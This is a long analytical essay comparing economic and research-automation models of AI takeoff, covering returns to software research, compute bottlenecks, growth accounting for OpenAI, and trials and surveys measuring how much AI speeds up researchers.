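Forethought's models treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of copies. They count a doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of "software", a figure that Davidson and Houlden base on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. If it counted as only one doubling, their median r would be 0.6 instead of 1.2, with their other adjustments unchanged, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. Forethought acknowledges that the unit of software is unclear before full automation, so a lab could measure its efficiency gains precisely and still not know the r these models use.

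Forethought's simulations also use a Cobb-Douglas form, in which compute sets no hard ceiling on progress. Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), judges that assumption slightly too generous. The AI 2027 model tracks taste instead, because better-chosen experiments help even when compute is scarce. It allows a singularity driven only by taste even when r, measured from efficiency alone, is below 1.

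The two approaches could therefore give different predictions from the same data. Suppose a lab found that efficiency returns were about 0.8, while successive AI systems were getting much better at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model could still produce a fast takeoff. Forethought's model would produce one only if the initial speedup were very large or if someone raised the exchange rate between smarter AI and more copies. In Tadepalli's model, progress would eventually slow, because greater capability can't make up for weak efficiency returns. If instead efficiency returns were well above 1 and AI systems had stopped getting better at choosing experiments, Forethought's model would favor acceleration, but the main reason AI 2027 gives for expecting acceleration would no longer hold.

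## What compute-centric, GATE and compute-bottleneck models predict before full automation

Compute-centric models start years before full automation, when AI can do only a small share of useful work. They assume that, with 2020 algorithms, some amount of compute would have been enough to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, and that better algorithms lower that amount. The forecast depends on how fast effective compute grows and how much more of it AI needs to go from doing some tasks to doing all of them.

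### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. "Readily" means automation would be profitable and firms could adapt to it within a year. Davidson calls this period takeoff, but it begins before AI has fully automated coding and ends before superintelligence.

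The key parameter is the compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every task than one that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000-fold, and he finds anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size would cross the gap, which implies a gap of about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest something closer to 100-fold. If AI can learn the last tasks only from examples that take months to complete, the gap could exceed 100,000-fold.

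Davidson estimates the time to cross the gap in several steps.

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with human investment only | 8 |
| Fuller model, with human investment only | 12 |
| Fuller model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 |

The 80% interval for the last row is 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is below the five-year estimate partly because the simulations exclude combinations of inputs under which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Excluding these combinations lowers the median gap to about 2,000-fold.

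In the model, investment accelerates once AI can automate about 6% of tasks and its potential is widely recognized. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap, while global spending on chips doubles about every three years. If the gap between automating 20% of tasks and full automation is narrow, the increase in the largest run's share can take AI across it very quickly, but this increase can happen only once. If labs have already concentrated their chips before AI can automate 20% of tasks, full automation comes sooner, but getting there from 20% takes longer.

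Partial automation also speeds up research. As in Kwa's model, output doubles when AI does half of all research tasks. If AI also does far more of those tasks than people did, output can rise up to eightfold. At 75% automation, output rises by a factor of 4 to 64. Limited compute for experiments holds software research back further.

The table shows how many years each quantity takes to double in the median simulation.

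| Years before full automation | Software efficiency | Computation per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In Davidson's compute-centric model, software progress barely accelerates until the last few years before full automation, so someone watching it closely might get about two years' warning. Growth in world output gives an earlier signal, but Davidson considers the predicted growth rates too high because the model ignores delays in deploying AI.

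The absolute speeds in the table are a poor guide to how close the world is to full automation. METR's simpler model, discussed below, assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. That is a doubling every five months, which would fall between the last two rows. But Davidson deliberately assumed a slow starting rate, with software doubling every two and a half years, so faster growth today may only mean that the starting rate was too low. A doubling time that keeps shrinking would be evidence for the feedback loop. In Davidson's model, it halves between five years and two years before full automation.

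Recent trends make the model predict much faster progress. In Davidson's simple calculation, effective compute grows about threefold a year. METR's inputs for 2026 imply 13-fold annual growth (fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from compute), which would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about three and a half years without any help from AI. When Davidson cut the median training requirement from about 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median crossing time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. Rerunning the model with both faster input growth and lower training requirements brings full automation forward to about 2030.

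A compute-centric model can also imply a fast takeoff. Davidson's forecast is slow before full automation, but he expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive tasks, because the new AI would increase the labor available for software research more than tenfold. The first doubling of software efficiency would then take a month or less.

### GATE makes investment part of the model

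Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment in AI, whereas Davidson had to guess how investors would respond to better AI. In the model, a hypothetical planner divides the world's income each year between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software to maximize people's long-run welfare. More compute lets AI do more tasks and lets the planner run more "digital workers" on each. The economy grows, and the planner puts some of the extra income back into AI.

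Two features slow this loop. The first is adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion disproportionately expensive. In Epoch AI's default settings, the cost of adding chips rises roughly with the fourth power of the rate of expansion, compared with the square for ordinary capital. Chip factories typically take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production.

The second is complementarity between tasks. The default elasticity of substitution between different kinds of work is about 0.6, so tasks that AI can't do limit the value of those it can. This elasticity is separate from σ, which applies to labor and compute within AI research.

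*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, even with these brakes, the model's default settings produce world economic growth above 20% a year when AI can automate only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can automate 50–70%. The model predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely.

They then add three more obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers can't move out of automated tasks. With these obstacles, predicted growth is still 12% a year when AI can automate 40% of tasks.

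The investment figures are even further from reality. In Epoch AI's March 2025 announcement, the planner immediately spends nearly $20 trillion a year on AI, and by June Potlogea and Ho put the optimal figure for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that the five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital investment that year, with an estimated $755 billion for 2026. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely. When they allow for both investor doubt and benefits that investors don't capture, the optimum falls only to 15% of world output, still many times actual spending.

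GATE's defaults also predate the recent acceleration in software. They set software growth at 70% a year, far below METR's fivefold figure. With the default settings, AI needs nearly a million times more effective compute to do all tasks than to do 20% of them. Epoch AI based that range partly on a trend of five orders of magnitude per decade. Crossing the range would take about 12 years at that rate, but a little over five at 13-fold growth a year. These times are calculated outside the model, since GATE computes the growth of compute internally. GATE also caps software improvement at 10,000-fold by default, and fivefold annual growth would reach that cap in under six years if it didn't slow down first.

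GATE is not very informative about takeoff after full automation. Its default value for r, 1.25, is almost the same as Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, but the model has no software explosion because it measures research effort in money. *GATE* (2025) explains that the equations don't track human or AI research labor separately. Better AI therefore speeds up research only by making the economy richer and leading the planner to spend more, and doubling the software research budget raises the pace of software progress by just 10%. Potlogea and Ho note that a software explosion could occur in GATE only if the whole world economy grew by about 1,000% a year. Someone who expects a software-driven takeoff would reject that link between software progress and economic growth, so GATE's results are not evidence against that view.

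### The case that experiments and capital set the pace

The strongest argument for a slow takeoff is that a shortage of compute for experiments will limit AI progress even when AI labor is abundant. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, and Tamay Besiroglu, who coordinated it, are among its best-known proponents. On this view, researchers can't tell which machine learning ideas work without using compute to test them. Abundant AI labor would let a lab choose and run its experiments more efficiently, but only as a one-time gain. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so each further advance needs more experiments, and progress eventually slows if the stock of chips is fixed.

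An Epoch AI essay that Forethought quotes argues that if labor and compute are complements, software progress can accelerate only until compute becomes the constraint. Nobody had a good estimate of how complementary they are in AI research, so the essay used Oberfield and Raval's estimate for American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is 0.7. According to the essay, a value that low would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. With equal weights on labor and compute, it would cap software progress at roughly six times today's pace, regardless of how many AI researchers a lab had or how capable they were.

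Physical limits may also apply outside the lab. Davidson's 2023 model includes machines and equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" was that unlimited human-level AI with no additional capital would raise world output only about sixfold.

The time needed to move data may also limit the size of training runs. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph in which this severely restricts runs larger than about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even with GATE's full 10,000-fold improvement in software, a run at the top of that range would be about 30 times too small for full automation under the default settings. Letting the AI compute for longer on each task could make up the difference.

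One of Davidson's replies for Forethought is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given capability. Algorithms also kept improving over the past decade even though labs could run fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. That weighs against the objection that only experiments of this size matter and that their number is fixed.

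The disagreement is partly about the maximum speed of progress. Davidson finds a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible, because a lab with unlimited talent could do so much to speed up its work, such as redesigning experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. He concedes that a skeptic could accept a lower maximum. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

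### A simpler model that leaves out the fast parts

METR's simpler model tests how much forecasts depend on the more contested assumptions behind AI 2027. It has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. Changing just one of those 33, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa did not model research taste as a separate skill and assumed that AI automates a growing share of AI research but never all of it. In the model, progress on automated tasks can't compensate for slow progress on the others. Kwa also assumed that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while the human workforce doubles annually until 2029 and then grows 10% a year.

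The median simulation still passes 99% automation of AI research in 2032, late in the year according to the summary and around mid-year according to the detailed results. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times today's research output and software at least a thousand times as efficient. Kwa concludes that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 in any reasonable model, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

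One assumption, that labor and compute combine in Cobb-Douglas form, instead tends to bring the date forward. Kwa argues that this makes little difference because the ratio of effective labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

METR's model estimates when automation arrives but doesn't cover how long takeoff lasts afterward, and Kwa notes that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than the model suggests. The result weakens one argument for a long wait before automation, since someone can doubt both complete coding automation and superhuman taste and still expect almost all AI research to be automated within about six years.

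### Signs to look for before full automation

In the compute-centric models, automation spreads gradually. As the share of tasks AI can automate rises from 20% to 100%, GATE's default curve adds about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Davidson's best-guess gap, the increase in effective compute needed to cover that same range, implies an average of 20 points. If AI went from a fifth of tasks to nearly all of them with only a tenfold increase, the gaps in both models would be far too wide. Automation that started early and then spread slowly would be evidence for a wide gap.

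Economic effects also come early. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. In GATE, investment rises before AI produces much value, because the planner anticipates full automation. Actual investment is also rising quickly. Cloud companies' spending doubled in an estimated one year, much faster than the three-year doubling Davidson assumed for chip spending. But investment also grows rapidly in the AI 2027 scenario, so the boom is only weak evidence for one model over another.

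A better test would be whether a lab automates most of its own research while the world economy is still growing at about 3% a year. That outcome would fit AI 2027 well but would be hard to reconcile with GATE, where large gains in AI capability come with large gains in output. Davidson's model could partly accommodate it with the assumption that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

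Labs should also be short of experiment compute. In the average run of METR's model, compute per human or AI coder falls, and in the simulations where automation comes fastest, it is far below today's level by 2030. It stays about the same if 99% automation takes until the mid-2030s. Rapid automation also causes a compute shortage, so a shortage alone isn't evidence of a slow takeoff. The bottleneck view also predicts that each increase in AI labor will speed up research less than the one before.

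The table shows how much software progress speeds up when AI multiplies research labor and compute stays fixed, under three sets of assumptions. The first uses the middle of METR's parameter ranges, where the labor exponent is about 0.21. The second uses the manufacturing elasticity with equal weights, and the third uses Redwood Research's labor exponent of 0.55.

| Labor multiplied by | METR's model | σ = 0.7, equal weights | Redwood Research |
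|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 12.6 |

The comparison is rough because METR's multiplier is equivalent to adding workers, while Redwood's makes the same workers faster. Still, METR's model has the smallest speedups, even though it has no ceiling. Before full automation, a low weight on labor can hold back progress more than a low elasticity does.

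If two thirds of AI progress comes from software, AI labor would have to make software progress 2.5 times as fast to double a lab's overall pace. That takes a labor multiplier of about 80 with METR's middle values, 11 or 12 with the manufacturing elasticity, and 5 with Redwood's exponent. If AI doubled a lab's pace with a multiplier well below 80, that would be strong evidence that METR's central weight on labor is too low. If the multiplier reached 10 and the overall pace had risen by less than half, Redwood's exponent would look too high, and the case for a compute bottleneck would be much stronger.

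## What pre-automation data can and cannot reveal about the models' parameters

Before AI does all the work of AI research, the three families of models expect the following.

| Quantity | AI 2027 authors' models | Semi-endogenous models | Compute-centric models and GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift | Rises steeply; Kokotajlo has coding uplift going from 2 in August 2026 to about 20 at the Automated Coder | No forecast, since the simulations start at full automation | 2 when AI does half of research tasks, 10 at 90%; GATE doesn't track it |
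| Software speedup | Rises far less than uplift, with a limit of about 15 from coding alone | One variant assumes a five-year climb from 1.1 to between 2 and 32 | Small until the last two or three years |
| σ | About 0.87 | 1 | 1 in METR's simpler model, 0.7 in the compute-bottleneck argument, absent from GATE |
| r | 1.6 to 2.8 in the April 2025 model; equivalent to about 0.8 in the current one | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.25 in GATE, about 1.4 in METR's model |
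| Taste improvement | AI matches a lab's median researcher when coding is about ten times as fast | No separate term | No separate term |
| Investment | An input that follows a set schedule | Compute stays constant | Accelerates early, and in GATE enormously |

In the current AI Futures Model, the ratio of m (how fast taste improves) to β (how fast ideas get harder to find) takes the place of r. The AI Futures Project's median values, 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, give a ratio of about 0.8. In METR's simpler model, the exponents on labor and compute add up to about 0.9, and dividing that by the model's middle value for β, 0.65, gives an r of about 1.4.

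The current central values of r therefore run from 0.8 to 1.4, all within Forethought's range. Choosing between the models using r would require measuring it much more precisely than anyone has so far.

### A steady trend fixes only a ratio

A parameter is identifiable if different values would produce different data. Several of the most important parameters in these models are not identifiable as long as labor, compute and software all grow at steady rates.

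When growth is steady, the Jones equation reduces to:

growth rate of software = r × growth rate of research effort

Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r, but it doesn't separate r's two components, λ (the penalty for parallel work) and φ (the effect of past progress on further progress). For example, r is 1.2 both when λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5 and when λ is 0.3 and φ is 0.75, and a lab would see the same steady growth in both cases. If its research effort then jumped tenfold, software progress would immediately become four times as fast in the first case but only twice as fast in the second.

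Steady growth can hide σ too. If labor and compute both quadruple, research effort quadruples whether the two are complements or substitutes.

### Growth accounting for OpenAI

Epoch AI has applied this method to OpenAI for the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means the quantity multiplies by e^1.1, or about 3, every year.

- Software efficiency grows at 1.1 (threefold a year).
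- Compute spending grows at 1.3 (3.7-fold a year).
- Staff grows at 0.85 (2.3-fold a year).
- Compute accounts for about 0.67 of research spending, and labor for the rest.

Research effort then grows at about 1.15 (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), and r is about 0.96 (1.1 / 1.15). If AI took over the research and effort rose in proportion to the number of AI researchers, progress would almost sustain itself.

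That last step assumes compute is not a bottleneck. If labor and compute combine in Cobb-Douglas form and compute stays fixed, only labor's one-third share counts, and the effective return falls to about 0.32.

If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and there is no penalty for parallel work, ten doublings take just under a year without a compute bottleneck and about 18 years with the Cobb-Douglas bottleneck. OpenAI's history fits both forecasts equally well because the company has never multiplied its research labor many times over while holding compute fixed.

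The weight on compute is uncertain. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute's share 59%. The share rises to about 75% if we count only research staff but include their equity and a broader set of research costs. Epoch AI used the average of the two shares. It assumed competitive markets, in which an input's share of spending equals its weight in producing research.

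The next table repeats the calculation with other inputs. The weight of 0.45 is Redwood Research's guess, and the fivefold software growth rate comes from METR's simpler model.

| Software growth per year | Weight on compute | r | Return with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3-fold | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 3-fold | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
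| 5-fold | 0.67 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| 5-fold | 0.45 | 1.53 | 0.84 |

Changing the weight on compute barely affects r, but it changes the return with compute fixed by more than a factor of two. None of the combinations raises that return above 1. Faster measured software growth would make an explosion look more likely, but under Cobb-Douglas an explosion would also require a low weight on compute, which can't be inferred from the growth rates.

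Davidson and Houlden also assume constant compute in their median r of 1.2, but they reduce their estimate by only a quarter to account for it. They argue that the most valuable experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, so growth in compute never let labs run many more of them, and losing that growth would have little effect. If they had used Epoch AI's two-thirds reduction instead and kept their other adjustments, their median would be about 0.5, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

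The growth accounting also leaves out research taste, so every number in it is compatible with AI 2027's forecast of a fast takeoff.

### Why even r is uncertain

Epoch AI also estimated r using counts of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was very large. Reducing them by two-thirds to account for fixed compute would bring all three below 1.

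Both methods miss research from other fields and institutions. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work that made it possible. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research. Academia has probably grown more slowly than the labs. If so, total research effort has also grown more slowly than the labs' effort, and the true r is higher than estimated. If effort grew at 0.9 instead of 1.15, r would be 1.2.

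The method also assumes that software progress has been steady, because researchers have only an average growth rate to work with. A one-time gain from a new training method would raise that average and make the estimate of r too high. Kokotajlo suspected in December 2025 that something like this had caused the recent acceleration in benchmarks. Labs had started scaling up reinforcement learning very quickly in 2024, a pace they couldn't sustain once it took up most of their training compute. Kokotajlo therefore tentatively expected growth to fall back toward its long-run rate.

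The Jones equation also has no firm limit on parallel work, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time to run, and some ideas depend on the results of earlier ones. An alternative equation limits what extra researchers can achieve at any given level of software, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

Economists designed the equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a takeoff, research labor could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years, and differences too small to measure today could become decisive. Forethought calculates that a σ of about 0.83 would limit software progress to roughly 30 times its current pace, even with unlimited superintelligent labor. The Cobb-Douglas form has no such limit, but with equal weights and four times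 today's labor, it gives a speedup of 2.0, barely above the 1.9 with the same σ of 0.83.

### The parameters that matter most are hard to measure

In the AI Futures Model, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to the taste slope, which is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other parameters could each extend that period beyond six and a half years. The table compares the main parameters by how well anyone could measure them before full automation.

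| Parameter | Measurable before full automation? | Current basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taste slope | Yes, by testing successive AI systems on choosing experiments | AI's progress through the human range at other skills, plus early results from one taste test |
| Gap between median and top human taste | Yes, inside labs | Mostly surveys |
| AI's taste when coding is fully automated | Only shortly beforehand | Guesswork |
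| Slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute | Yes, by experiment | Informal polls |
| Software speedup from unlimited coding labor | Partly, as coding uplift grows | Guesswork, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 |
| Past rate of software progress | Yes, by comparing old and new algorithms | Estimates that disagree widely |
| Distance from the best human researcher to superintelligence | No | Extrapolation |

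The taste slope is the most promising target because it has a large effect and researchers can already test for it. Individual median estimates at the AI Futures Project still ranged from 2.3 to 3 in August 2026.

The speedup from unlimited coding labor will be easier to bound from below than from above. If coding tools alone made software progress three times as fast, that would rule out the bottom of the 2-to-201 range. Ruling out the top would take much longer, because a lab would have to keep adding coding labor until adding more no longer sped up progress.

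Tests on human researchers cannot show how much far superhuman research taste would increase the value of experiments. The model assumes that each standard deviation of taste multiplies an experiment's value by the same factor. A survey of 12 people roughly supports this within the human range. If the pattern continued beyond that range, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable as the median researcher's, but experiments that good may not exist.

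Labor's weight in research has little effect on when METR's simpler model reaches 99% automation, because labor and compute both grow quickly until then. The model could therefore predict automation dates accurately for years without providing much evidence about that weight, even though a takeoff with fixed compute would depend heavily on it. With compute fixed, the model's middle parameter values imply a return of about a third, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure.

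Measuring uplift over time would help estimate the steepness of the automation curve, a parameter that does affect timelines. Suppose researcher uplift was at most 1.25 at the start of 2025 and 1.6 a year later. In METR's model, this means the automated share of research rose from at most 20% to 37.5%. If effective compute grew 13-fold that year, going from 50% to 73% automation would take at most a 19-fold increase in effective compute, which would rule out much of METR's assumed range of 4.5-fold to 67-fold. If effective compute grew 45-fold, the limit would be 77-fold, which would not narrow the range. Even a perfect measurement of uplift would therefore be of limited use without a good estimate of software progress.

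The compute gap in Davidson's model, between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them, has the same problem. AI's progress across the gap will eventually show how wide it is, but until then the evidence is mostly analogies. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* suggests that chimpanzees might be unable to do even 20% of human tasks, though human brains have only about three times as many synapses. If so, the gap could be quite narrow. Given this uncertainty, the paper estimates about a 15% chance of crossing the gap within a year and a 60% chance within five.

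### One acceleration, several explanations

METR found that Anthropic's capability pace had roughly doubled, but this finding doesn't identify which model parameters to change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. Three months earlier, they had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026, even in their most aggressive distribution. This is strong evidence against the August version of the model as a whole. They looked for the cause in both the model's parameters and its structure, but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

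They also kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In the median one, AI's research taste already equals that of a median researcher in September 2026, and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. But METR estimated only the pace of progress. Good taste appears in the matching simulations because it is one way the model can produce such fast progress, and a looser compute bottleneck could produce it too. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold pace in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than most simulations that match only the November one.

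Experiment compute is another possible explanation for the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that compute for experiments is a likely cause.

With Redwood Research's weights, a doubled pace implies a researcher uplift of about 5 if AI labor caused all of it. If Anthropic also had twice as much experiment compute as it would have had on its earlier trend, the implied uplift would be only 3. Outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing how Anthropic divides its compute. Even with inside access, METR's evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the confidential evidence.

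Tadepalli also points out that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from automated AI research to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything as a continuation of the same process. Many people with longer timelines think that step depends on factors outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. They could accept all of METR's findings and still expect a slow takeoff.

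### What would separate the parameters

To measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, researchers need the two inputs to grow at different rates. Assuming equal weights, if labor rises tenfold while compute only doubles, research effort rises 3.3-fold when σ is 0.5, 4.5-fold when it is 1, and 5.2-fold when it is 2. AI labor is starting to create this imbalance.

The ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude, and neither input has become a hard bottleneck. This is a good argument against a σ far below 1, at least if total compute is the input that matters. If what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, past data contain much less variation to learn from. Whitfill and Wu's regression estimates of σ are so far apart because one version of their model uses total compute and the other uses the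 number of these near-frontier experiments.

Ordinary differences in compute are also hard to interpret, because a lab may buy more chips when its research is already going well. A sudden shock would be more informative. Suppose a data center delay left a lab with half its planned experiment compute but the same staff and AI tools. With no parallel-work penalty, software progress would slow by about 37% if compute's weight is two thirds, and by about 27% if it is 0.45. To tell these two weights apart, the lab would have to measure software progress accurately over a fairly short period, or the shock would have to be larger.

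Labs could also randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute to measure how much progress depends on it. Randomizing the teams' access to AI tools as well would help to measure σ by showing whether AI labor is worth less to a team that is short of compute. Testing whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones would show how far small experiments can replace large ones. Another experiment could measure how much software progress comes from better training data, which might be harder for AI to improve without outside help, although AI can already filter data and create new training problems.

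A short experiment can't directly measure φ, since ideas get noticeably harder to find only over many doublings of software efficiency. But if an experiment determined λ, researchers could combine it with the old growth data to estimate φ. With r at 0.96, a λ of 0.5 would imply a φ of about 0.48. The main obstacle is that testing whether an algorithm works at the scale of the largest training runs takes enough compute for such a run, which only a few companies have.

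## How much AI raises researchers' productivity

Estimates of researcher uplift at Anthropic in 2026 run from about 1.5 to 12. Uplift grew over the year, but most of the spread comes from differences in method. Nobody can observe what the same staff would have achieved without AI, so researchers measure proxies such as the time a task takes, the gain staff report, or the amount of code they write.

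### Randomized trials

Randomized trials give the cleanest evidence, but they have become harder to run as AI has improved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first one METR ran. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces couldn't inflate the measured benefit of AI.

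Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. That later estimate implies AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their relative speed by about half. Experts did worse, with those in economics forecasting time savings of 39% and those in machine learning 38%.

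The slowdown result is now out of date. It was measured on projects that averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers knew these projects very well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is still relevant, because most later estimates of uplift depend on somebody's judgment of how long the work would have taken without AI.

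METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (about 1.2 times as fast), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (about 1.04 times as fast). Both confidence intervals include a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

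A trial can miss much of AI's uplift if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on three quarters of a developer's work and 50% on the rest. If the developer submits only the first kind of task, the trial will show a 5% saving when the true figure is about 16%. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so their recorded hours did not accurately measure how long a task took.

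METR therefore treats the results as a probable lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer AI tools as a material acceleration but calls this kind of trial unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger effects in the same data and found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These figures are far below the speedups people report for themselves, but the data don't cover the tasks that developers held back.

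One way around the problem is to give every participant AI and compare models. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup.

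That figure compares two AI models, so calculating Fable 5's uplift over unaided work requires an estimate of Opus 4.6's uplift. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.3 times as fast as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them about 2.3 times as fast, at least on this task. Making a script run faster also suits AI well because a program can score every attempt, which isn't true of deciding which experiment is worth running. Still, METR could repeat the comparison with each new generation of models to build up a series, even if people refuse to work without AI.

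### What staff report

Anthropic has asked its own staff several times how much AI helps them.

| AI model | When | Respondents | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | Fewer than 20 | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 16 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 130 | 4x |
| Best internal model | October 2026 | Informal Slack polls | About 12x on average |

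The rise is steep, but the questions, samples and averages all changed over the same period. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff answered the October polls with emoji reactions and that METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

People also interpret the question differently. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth). The median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording.

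The same AI tool can produce very different estimates of how much it raises productivity. Suppose a researcher spent 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on other work before AI made coding seven times as fast.

- Last year's weekly tasks would now take about 23 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.75.
- If the researcher still codes for 20 hours, this week's tasks would have taken 160 hours without AI, a speedup of 4.
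- If coding and other work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, the week's work is worth √7, or about 2.6, times as much as before.

The third number is the uplift. The second is bigger because it counts every extra hour's worth of code at full value, including code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff report the second number. If so, a reported 4x would be consistent with a true uplift of about 2.6x, or less if the extra code was mostly trivial.

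Studies that estimate how long AI-assisted work would have taken without AI have the same bias. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the tasks in 5,305 coding transcripts from seven of its technical staff. The estimated time savings per person ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. Epoch AI applied a similar method to engineers working on OpenAI's Codex and treats its result as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

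METR's survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the lowest gains of any group.

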